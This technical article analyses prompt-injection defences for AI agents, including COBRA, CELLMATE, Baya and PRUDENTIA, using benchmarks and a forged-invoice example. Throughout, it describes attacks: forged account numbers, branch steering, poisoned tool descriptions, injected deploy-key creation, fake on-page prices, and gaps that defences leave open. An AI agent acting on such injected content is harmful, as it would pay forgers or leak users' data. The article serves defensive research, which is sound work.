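PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 interventions and FIDES needed 7.8, and FIDES also completed more tasks without help. These totals leave out failed tasks, so an agent that completes fewer tasks may appear to need less help. PRUDENTIA was also more expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4 to 6 US cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with about 1.5 to 3 cents for FIDES.

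Kolluri and colleagues also ran PRUDENTIA on 84 cases from WASP, the benchmark that plants instructions on web pages. It blocked every attack and needed no interventions with any of the four models they tried. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text.

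Kolluri and colleagues did not test with real users. They counted the interventions in runs without an attack and assumed the user would approve them all. In runs with an attack, they assumed the user would notice it and refuse, but people in the approval studies often failed to do so.

Counting interventions also gives every answer equal weight, although endorsing data can have wider effects than approving a call. If an attacker wrote one of the ten jobs in the email, a user who endorses the email endorses that job too, and the trusted-action policy won't stop it. With the forged Novak invoice, a user asked to approve the call at least sees the account number just before the money leaves. If the user endorses the invoice instead, its account number becomes trusted, and the agent can pay the forger without asking again.

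## Limits fixed before the untrusted data is read

The label checks block the original Novak request even when the invoice is genuine, because whether the agent pays depends on the email. Another approach allows this dependence, but only within limits that the planner sets before any part of the system opens the email. Those limits can allow an invoice for 460 euros but block one for 48,000 euros or one with a stranger's account number.

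COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues built to defend against branch steering, sets its limits before the untrusted data is read. For each branch of the plan, its planner specifies which sites and tools the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there, and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing request against the limits of the branch that is running.

### The invoice program with limits

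For the Novak request, the planner could set these limits:

| Branch | Permitted operation | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is under 500 euros | Pay | Novak's saved account | Above 0 and below 500 euros |
| Any other result | None | – | – |

Suppose the program itself still takes the account number from the email, as the first version did. A forger's number now reaches the check just before the payment, doesn't match the saved account, and stops the payment. Let $s$ be the saved account, and assume that the program still shows the description of the work after a blocked payment. The reachable outcomes are then

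$$R_{\text{lim}}(p) = \{[\text{show}(w)]\} \,\cup\, \{[\text{pay}(s,m),\ \text{show}(w)] : 0 < m < 500\}.$$

That leaves 50,000 possible payment outcomes, including no payment. The same limits affect the other versions of the program differently. As before, $A$ is the number of accounts the bank can pay.

| Version of the program | Payment outcomes without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Account taken from the email | $1 + 49{,}999A$ | 50,000 |
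| Amount requested twice, once to test and once to pay | Any amount to any account | 50,000 |
| Saved account, with a fallback for a change of bank | $1 + 49{,}999A$ | 50,000 |
| Saved account, no fallback | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The limits add no protection to the last program because it was already careful. They help when the planner writes a careless plan but doesn't repeat the mistake in the limits. If the planner writes a fallback for a change of bank and then sets limits that allow the fallback to pay any account, the forger can collect the money again.

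A lower maximum would reduce the possible loss further. If the honest bill is 420 euros, Novak can overcharge by up to 79.99 euros under the user's own limit, but by at most 40 euros if the maximum is 460. The agent would then refuse an honest bill for 470, though. The email's author would still control the description $w$ under any limit on the payment.

The user may have no saved account for Novak. If neither the request nor a source the plan authorises supplies a security-critical value, COBRA asks the user for it before the plan runs. Unlike an approval prompt in the middle of the task, this question can't contain the forger's account number. A user who doesn't know Novak's number might still copy the forger's from the email.

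### From the plan to a blocked request

COBRA turns a request into enforceable limits in several steps:

1. The planner writes a program from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary code parses the program and records its branches, the variable each condition depends on, and any destinations it names.
3. The planner writes limits for each branch and action. It has still received nothing from the websites the agent will visit.
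4. The interpreter runs the program. A quarantined model reads the screen and returns values in a declared form, such as a number or a date, or reports that it can't see the information.
5. When a condition selects a branch, a component called the Branch Resolution Hub fills in that branch's limits with the current values and adds the limits of any branches around it. When the program leaves the branch, its permissions end.
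6. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the network, check each web request and each call to a tool over the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

For example, if the limits require a price field to contain $40, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in that field. A value that is missing or has the wrong type also fails the check.

The proxies check requests because a browser request, unlike a click, usually has a fixed meaning. For instance, a request to `/loans/{id}/approve` approves a loan whichever button triggered it.

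### Descriptions of what a website can do

To limit a payment's amount, a proxy must identify which requests are payments and which field holds the amount. MCP tools come with names and typed arguments, but websites rarely publish anything similar. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposed that site owners publish an "agent sitemap" that matches each type of web request to the operation it performs. COBRA uses these sitemaps and a modified version of CELLMATE's proxy.

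If a site has no approved sitemap, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA with and without sitemaps on 19 attacks from the WASP benchmark that require an unauthorised web request. Without sitemaps, COBRA blocked the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19, and the agent still completed every legitimate task.

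In one of the 14, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected text makes it create a deploy key, which gives access to the project's code. Both requests go to GitLab, so a limit on destinations can't distinguish them. The sitemap identifies them as different operations, and the plan permits only the comment.

Someone has to write the sitemaps and keep them current. Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that crawls a site and drafts a sitemap with the help of a model. Drafts that no human had corrected covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 OSWorld-MCP tasks that used a website, and in 18 of 26 forum tasks from WebArena. If a draft leaves out a field, the planner can't limit that field.

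The site's owner is supposed to correct the draft, and each user then approves the published version. Under COBRA, the user is meant to review the whole file, including its plain-language descriptions. That may be realistic for a small site, but GitLab's programming interface has 1,028 operations (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*). Few users would check so many entries carefully, so in practice most would rely on the owner or whoever else reviewed the list.

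### One set of limits for the whole session

CELLMATE is simpler than COBRA. It runs as a browser extension around an ordinary agent, which reads web pages and chooses its own next steps. Before the agent starts, a model selects permissions for the task from a list that the site's developers or another trusted source wrote in advance, and the user confirms the selection. Those permissions stay in force until the user changes them.

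In one example, the user lets an agent buy something on Amazon if the total is at most 50 dollars. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the sitemap specifies which element of the checkout page displays it. The extension reads that element, stores the value, and compares it with the maximum when the agent places the order. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page has updated, the stored total is too low. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing down rapid actions.

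A hijacked agent could also place two orders for 49 dollars each. To prevent this, CELLMATE can count requests and allow only one order. In COBRA, the committed plan already fixes the number of purchases.

Meng and colleagues tested the worst case by replacing the agent with scripts that carried out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks directly. CELLMATE's browser extension permitted only what the user's task needed, and it blocked all 12. It also made page navigation 7% to 15% slower. They chose attacks that needed a forbidden operation, and they acknowledge that CELLMATE can't prevent misuse of a permitted one.

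For the Novak request, CELLMATE could permit one payment below 500 euros to the saved account. An injected instruction could still make the agent pay 480 euros when the invoice was for 620. Zingrillo and colleagues say they limit each branch separately because of cases like this. In COBRA, the branch for invoices of 500 euros or more does not permit any payment. The email could still lead to a payment of 480 euros, but only if it stated that amount or deceived the quarantined model into returning it.

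### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test each part of COBRA. The benchmark has 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to clinical doses. Some tasks appear in several versions, giving 199 attack cases and 138 runs without an attack. The tasks use four page layouts so the results don't depend on one arrangement of the screen.

The researchers ran each attack once against the complete system and once with the relevant protection switched off. They also ran 74 of the cases on two other agents, which lacked the features needed for the rest. One was a standard agent that chooses each action after reading the screen, and the other was the two-model agent of Foerster and colleagues. Both used the small UI-TARS model to read the screen, and the two-model agent, like COBRA, used GPT-5 as its planner.

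No attack succeeded against the complete COBRA system. The table shows the success rates in the other conditions.

| Protection tested | Attack cases | COBRA with it switched off | Two-model agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on field values | 26 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Checks on MCP calls | 15 | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
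| The same limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Values accepted only from authorised sources | 33 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Separation of planning from untrusted content | 9 | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| Permissions that end with their branch | 10 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Limits kept through four nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
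| All | 199 | 87.6% | 89.5% | 94.4% |

The two-model agent did only slightly better than the standard one, which suggests that separating the planner from untrusted content did little to stop these attacks. The column for COBRA with a protection switched off shows that the attacks could succeed and that the missing protection normally blocked them. Where the attack success rate stayed below 100%, another check stopped some of the attacks.

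COBRA kept 97% of its usefulness in the runs without an attack, blocking legitimate actions in four of the 138. Three of these errors came from the tests of permissions that end with their branch, and one from the tests of nested branches. Those two groups contain only 15 of the 199 attack cases, so the errors are concentrated in plans with complicated branching. Plans for real screens average about 40 branches, so COBRA could block legitimate actions more often there than it did in these runs.

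### What counts as a successful attack

The 0% depends on how STEER-Bench defines success, because an attack counts only if its harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment. If Novak raises its invoice from 420 to 499 euros, the payment stays within the limits and isn't counted. If the planner didn't limit which account could be paid, then on a strict reading a payment to a forger would violate no limit either. The result is therefore good evidence that COBRA enforces the limits it has, but weaker evidence that those limits are the right ones.

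The model that writes the plan also sets COBRA's limits. It does this before reading any untrusted content, so an attacker can't influence it, but it can still make mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote access rules in a single step. For 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something, the rule failed to forbid it correctly. The model also left out the ownership condition for 60% of the policies that had one. In a typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" gives access to every nurse.

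An equivalent mistake in the Novak case would be to permit payments to any saved payee. The comparison is indirect, because those were standing rules for organisations, whereas COBRA's planner writes temporary limits for one task using a list of known operations. But a syntax check can't find such errors, because the rules were valid code that permitted too much.

Choosing from limits that people have already written appears to be easier. Meng and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 select permissions for shopping, travel and software tasks, and each model chose the correct set at least 94% of the time. For 32 shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a maximum price, the models got everything right in 26 to 31 cases. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model chose a limit on items added to the shopping cart.

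Even correct limits let false values through. Suppose a clinic's agent may set a dose from 5 to 20 milligrams, depending on a laboratory result. A forged result could raise the dose from 5 to 20 milligrams and still stay within the limits. A narrower range would prevent this, but if the planner knew the right dose beforehand, the agent wouldn't need the result. The user could instead require the result to come from the laboratory's own system. COBRA can enforce this requirement if the planner names that source and the proxy can verify it.

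The threat model also assumes the attacker knows how COBRA works but can't inspect the plan or adapt to it. It therefore doesn't cover a supplier who works out the limit from earlier payments and keeps every bill just below it.

### Results on other benchmarks

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks and report that it blocked all 1,259 that its threat model covers. About 96% of those come from one benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), which adds a tool with a poisoned description to a real server. The result therefore mostly shows that COBRA resists poisoned tool descriptions that change a visible call.

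Of the other 53 attacks, 30 are OS-Harm attacks that COBRA's proxies can't inspect, but the split between planner and quarantined model stopped them anyway. COBRA's guarantees don't cover the remaining 23. Thirteen of these are the MCPTox cases with hidden server effects, two are WASP attacks that depend on what a permitted comment says, and eight exploit other weaknesses, such as bugs in the client or server software.

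In the MCPTox runs, COBRA completed 79% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 100% when nothing checked the calls. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the planner sometimes failing to produce a suitable plan, and less to the proxy blocking legitimate calls.

### How many tasks COBRA completes

OSWorld-MCP adds MCP tools to the OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues ran 361 of its tasks, allowing up to five attempts at each and 20 steps per attempt.

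| Model that operates the screen | COBRA's planner | Completed by a standard agent | Completed by COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |

The gain in the first row isn't evidence that COBRA's restrictions help an agent, because COBRA also had GPT-5 to write its plans, while the standard agent had only the small UI-TARS model. In each of the other two rows, both agents used the same model throughout, so these rows give a better estimate of how much the restrictions reduce performance. COBRA completed 39% fewer tasks than the standard agent with Kimi K2.5 and 24% fewer with Claude Sonnet 5.

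The effect varied widely between applications. With Sonnet 5, completed spreadsheet tasks fell from 35 to 14 out of 47, and completed tasks that used several applications fell from 34 to 16 out of 93. But in the image editor GIMP, completed tasks rose from 9 to 16 out of 26. Planning without seeing the screen probably suits tasks with a predictable sequence of menus better than tasks that depend on the contents of a particular file.

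On a sample of 20 tasks, COBRA completed six with GPT-5 as its planner but only two with a small model, UI-TARS, whose plans were shorter and more often failed to run. Pairing GPT-5 with UI-TARS cost about 33 cents per task in charges for outside models, which don't include UI-TARS because it ran on the researchers' own computers. Using Sonnet 5 for both roles cost about 63 cents.

The websites in these tasks had no approved sitemaps, so COBRA limited only which sites the agent could contact. On WASP, 14 of 19 attacks got through with that level of protection. The completion rates and the 0% attack rate therefore come from different configurations, and don't show that one configuration can achieve both. Limits on individual operations could block more legitimate steps, although an approved sitemap would also give the planner a list of the operations a site offers.

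### Prices on the screen, wording and other channels

Some values never appear in the request that the proxy checks. When an agent places an order, the browser may send only item numbers, and the shop's server calculates the total. COBRA must then use the quarantined model to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or review can contain a fake price. If the model returns $45 and the real total is $450, a $50 limit doesn't prevent the purchase.

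CELLMATE handles this case better when the sitemap identifies the page element that contains the total, because ordinary code reads that element and a fake total elsewhere on the page has no effect. But the site's owner has to keep the sitemap correct when the page changes. The method also doesn't work for a price that appears only inside an image, or in an application that isn't a web page.

Limits on free text are harder to define. Two comments can go to the same address in the same format, but only one may be offensive. A proxy can restrict a comment's length or remove its links, but a fixed rule can't reliably judge what the comment means. A model could judge it, but an attacker might deceive that model too. This is why COBRA leaves two of WASP's 21 attacks uncovered.

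Other actions bypass the proxies. A desktop email program sends messages through SMTP, a separate mail protocol, and a word processor writes directly to the disk. Suppose the agent prepares Novak's payment in a spreadsheet that the user's bank imports each evening. No payment request passes through the proxy, so COBRA can't compare the amount with the limit. Zingrillo and colleagues say the checks are difficult to extend because these programs have no common interface that describes what each action does.

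### Websites that offer named operations

Many of these gaps would narrow if agents didn't have to use screens. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that websites should offer agents a trusted interface of named operations with declared inputs and outputs. The agent would write a complete program using those operations before reading any content from the site, much as CaMeL does with its tools. A shop's interface could return the order total as a number in its own field, so the program could compare it with the user's limit without needing a model to find the price on a page.

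Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks from the WebArena benchmark to find out how many would suit this approach. Six people judged whether someone could write a program for each task using only the request and a complete interface. They concluded that 81% needed no language model while the program ran and the other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text. No task required new steps that the agent could learn only from the site.

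This was a judgement about the tasks, not a test of an agent, and it assumed interfaces that mostly don't exist. The forum in WebArena offers 16 operations, which are enough for only 33% of its tasks. Developers can fill the gaps with named functions that operate the web page. But if a model writes these functions while exploring a live site, a planted comment could make it write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to an attacker, and every later program that used the function would send data too. Piet and colleagues therefore want someone to validate the code before any planner relies on it.

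Chow and colleagues built such an agent, called Baya, and wrote the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. A standard agent with the same interfaces completed 66.7%, and one that could use only the browser completed 55.1%. No WASP attack influenced Baya's actions. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the standard agent with the interfaces, because it had to write and test a program for each task.

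When a program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times. The planner receives the old program and an error message from the trusted interface, such as a note that a field is missing. The message must not contain any of the site's content. Otherwise, an attacker could put instructions for the planner in a product name that the message repeats.

Neither Baya nor the proposal behind it protects data-flow integrity, and Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only change a task's outcome. Piet and colleagues label a task "safe" if its program needs no language model, such as adding the best noise-cancelling headphones under 200 dollars to the user's cart. Ordinary code can sort the products by rating and pick the first, so no injected instruction can affect the choice. But a seller with enough fake five-star ratings still gets the sale, and the 200-dollar limit only caps the user's loss.

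## What security tests and official guidance say about separation

How a test defines an attack can decide its result. Under Chow and colleagues' definition, a sale won with fake ratings would not count against Baya. The plain two-model design of Foerster and colleagues blocked every prompt-injection attack taken from the OS-Harm benchmark but failed against about nine in ten attacks from STEER-Bench.

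### Why the same design scored so differently

Zingrillo and colleagues ran both tests. Each of the 51 OS-Harm attacks contains an instruction for the agent to do something the user didn't request. Of these, 21 require an unauthorised web request, and the other 30 use routes such as outgoing email. The planner never reads the instruction, so the plan doesn't contain the extra step.

Most STEER-Bench attacks change a value in a permitted request, send the request somewhere else, or steer the agent into another branch, all without altering the planned steps. The plain two-model design doesn't check for any of these.

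An attack also needs to do less to succeed on STEER-Bench, which counts one harmful request as a success even if the attacker would need several more steps to profit from it. The success rate might have been lower if the benchmark had required the attacker to complete the whole theft.

The 89.5% figure matches an average of the failure rates for each group of attacks, weighted by the full size of each group. It can't be a simple percentage of the cases that ran, because only 74 of the 199 attack cases could run on this design, and 66 failures would give 89.2% while 67 would give 90.5%. The weighted groups contain 179 cases in total, so one group of 72, in which an operation moves between web requests and tool calls, accounts for 40% of the result. The weighting hardly matters in a comparison with a score of zero out of 51, but it would matter in a comparison of two designs a few points apart.

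The definition of success doesn't explain the whole difference either, because most of STEER-Bench's nine attacks meant to add an unplanned action also succeeded against this design.

Zingrillo and colleagues also ran the 21 web-request attacks from OS-Harm on an ordinary agent told to follow any instructions on the screen. All 21 succeeded when nothing checked the requests, but none did when COBRA's proxy limited which sites the agent could contact. The proxy still permitted the legitimate requests. This is stronger evidence for the proxy than a test on an agent without that instruction, which might have ignored some of the attacks anyway.

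### What each benchmark can detect

The table covers the four ways in which outside data can still influence a fixed plan: arguments, branches, selection and summaries.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful attack | Which of the four it can detect | What a zero supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | The agent achieves the attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker | Arguments, if a changed value achieves the goal; summaries, where the goal is a recommendation to the user | The tested injections did not achieve their goals |
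| WASP | The agent performs the attacker's action on a website, such as creating an access token | Arguments, in two attacks that depend on the wording of a permitted comment | The tested injections did not cause a forbidden operation |
| OS-Harm, injection cases | The agent carries out a harmful action that the user did not request | None of them directly | The tested injections did not add an action |
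| STEER-Bench | A request that violates the limits in force reaches the network or a tool server | Arguments and branches; selection, if the wrong choice violates a limit | The software enforced the limits it had |

None of the four systematically tests selection or summaries. STEER-Bench, for example, would not count a misleading description of Novak's work, because showing text to the user doesn't violate any limit.

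AgentDojo's gaps come partly from its choice of attacks. Choi and colleagues added forged records to it, which succeeded far more often than ordinary injected instructions, and Wang, Ma and colleagues used its tasks to test poisoned arguments. A report of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo therefore means little unless the researchers say which attacks they ran.

Researchers study attacks on selection mostly outside tool-using agents. The review by Wang, Li and colleagues lists 37 papers on attacks. Six cover attacks meant to change a score, and one covers attacks meant to change a ranking. The targets in these seven papers are automated reviewers, evaluators and a search system.

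The same review found that 14 of the 37 papers use automated search to find effective attack wording, while most tests of defences rely on handwritten templates. Better wording can affect a quarantined model, though not a planner that never receives it, so tests with handwritten attacks may overstate how often the quarantined model returns the right account number.

The number of attacks matters as well. Suppose each attack has the same chance $q$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attacks is then $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that a zero leaves plausible by the usual statistical standard:

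$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The value of $q$ is about 22% for the 12 attacks in Nikolić and colleagues' WASP test of masking, 3.5% for the 84 WASP cases that Kolluri and colleagues ran, and 5.7% for the 51 OS-Harm cases. Even these figures assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but real attackers look for methods that work and repeat them.

The calculation matters most for defences that rely on a model to resist attacks. When the protection comes from the design, a larger test of the same kind shows nothing about other channels. For example, an agent could refuse 10,000 instructions to forward bank statements and still pay the first forged invoice it receives.

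### What the official guidance claims

Official guidance mostly presents separating untrusted content from privileged actions as a way to reduce harm, and it contains little about the values inside an approved action.

In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and concludes that "the best we can hope for is reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks." If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

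David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Designers should therefore expect an attack to do as much harm as the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and should use ordinary software to limit what the system can do. The post also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

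The invoice program follows a literal reading of this rule. The email's sender has no right to make payments from the user's account, and the model that reads the email has no tools. But the model's answer goes to a payment tool that acts with the user's privileges. A stricter reading would apply the rule to the answer too, so the email could no longer set the account number or the amount. David C doesn't discuss values passed on this way, or branches or summaries.

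However, the post's own example involves selection. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The harm comes from the model's answer, so removing the model's tools wouldn't prevent it.

Databases solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and then insert the user's text purely as data. David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because a model has no such boundary between instructions and data inside its prompt. A split agent creates one outside the model, since the planner fixes the program and the email only supplies values. Those values can still be false, just as a parameterised query will store a forged account number.

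David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts. This would not reveal a forgery in the first invoice program, because the payment to the forger would be a successful call. If the program pays only the saved account and logs each mismatch, a forgery leaves a record that someone can investigate.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten design tenets for managing the identity of AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, with human involvement when the stakes are high. To stop a confused-deputy attack, an organisation has to combine several tenets, including least privilege and access decisions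 that don't depend on a model's judgement.

These measures limit the harm an agent can do, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. They separate the agent from its permissions, so a system could follow them while its planner reads untrusted text. Biometric Update describes prompt injection as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. A forged Novak invoice can work without expanding the agent's reach, because the agent already has permission to pay. The article doesn't mention values, branches or summaries.

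Google announced its security design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent's planner is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads web pages. An isolated model called the User Alignment Critic runs after the planner. It receives metadata about each proposed action, without the unfiltered web content, and approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and can try again. Repeated failures can return control to the user.

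Parker cites the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. But Chrome's design doesn't provide control-flow integrity, because a web page can influence which action the planner chooses next. The critic's judgement then partly determines whether that action runs. Parker writes that web content can't poison the critic "directly". A hijacked planner's proposed action might still mislead the critic.

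The design also limits the agent to one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate function, which doesn't read untrusted web content, decides whether a site is relevant enough to add. Content from unrelated sites stays hidden from the agent, even when it appears in a frame on a relevant page. This could stop some of the branch-steering attacks that Foerster and colleagues tested, if the advertisement came from another site. It wouldn't hide a false review on the shop's own page. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

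Chrome restricts one kind of value, the web addresses that a model writes. An agent can leak private data by putting it into an address, so ordinary software allows these addresses only if they are known and public. Parker doesn't describe a similar check on account numbers or amounts, and doesn't mention branches or summaries.

For the forged Novak invoice, the critic would have to judge a payment that appears to serve the user's goal. Parker doesn't say whether the metadata includes the account number. Even if it does, the critic would need the genuine number to compare it with. The user also has to confirm before the agent opens a banking site, and the agent will try to pause again before paying. The user may then be the only one able to notice the forgery.

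Google claims that these layers make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm. Its own tests use automatically generated malicious websites and prioritize attacks that could cause lasting damage, such as those involving financial transactions. Parker reports no success rates from these tests. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate breaches of the security boundaries.

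### A security claim for the invoice agent

A designer can state what the invoice agent guarantees without relying on an attack success rate. Take the version that pays only Novak's saved account $s$, with the limits fixed before the agent opens the email. Suppose it handles amounts in whole cents and runs only when the user asks. The claim could be:

1. The attacker may write the entire email, including the sender's display name, and may choose everything the quarantined model returns within its declared form. The attacker also knows the program.
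2. The trusted sources are the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the list of saved payees. The attacker can't change these or the software that runs the program, and the tools do only what their descriptions state.
3. In each run, the reachable outcomes are no payment, or one payment to $s$ of between 0.01 and 499.99 euros, followed in either case by any text $w$ shown to the user.
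4. The agent can therefore pay out at most 499.99 euros in one run, and at most $499.99n$ euros in $n$ runs.

If the user owes Novak $d$ euros on an invoice below the limit, the largest overpayment in one run is $499.99 - d$ euros. The worst case is an invented bill, where $d$ is zero and the user loses 499.99 euros unless Novak returns it. A dishonest Novak could collect this money, though an outside forger couldn't. An attacker can also prevent a genuine payment, and the program doesn't limit the resulting late fees or other consequences.

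A user who makes the request once a month for a year could lose up to 5,999.88 euros in unjustified payments. If the agent instead ran automatically whenever an email from Novak arrived, the attacker could choose $n$ by sending more emails, and might empty the account. The payment tool could prevent this with a total limit $C$ for the year, which would reduce the maximum to

$$\min(499.99n,\ C).$$

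The tool would have to keep the running total somewhere the emails can't change it. It would also block genuine bills once the user reached the limit.

The claim covers only what the agent does. If the text $w$ persuades the user to save a forger's account as Novak's, later runs could send up to 499.99 euros each to the forger. The user could also transfer a larger sum by hand, where the agent's limits don't apply.

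A designer can test the claim by replacing the quarantined model with a script that returns values an attacker might choose, such as a different account number, a negative amount or exactly 500 euros. A single payment to another account, or of 500 euros or more, would disprove the claim. The script should also return 499.996 euros, because the agent will pay 500.00 if the program checks the amount before the payment tool rounds it to the nearest cent.
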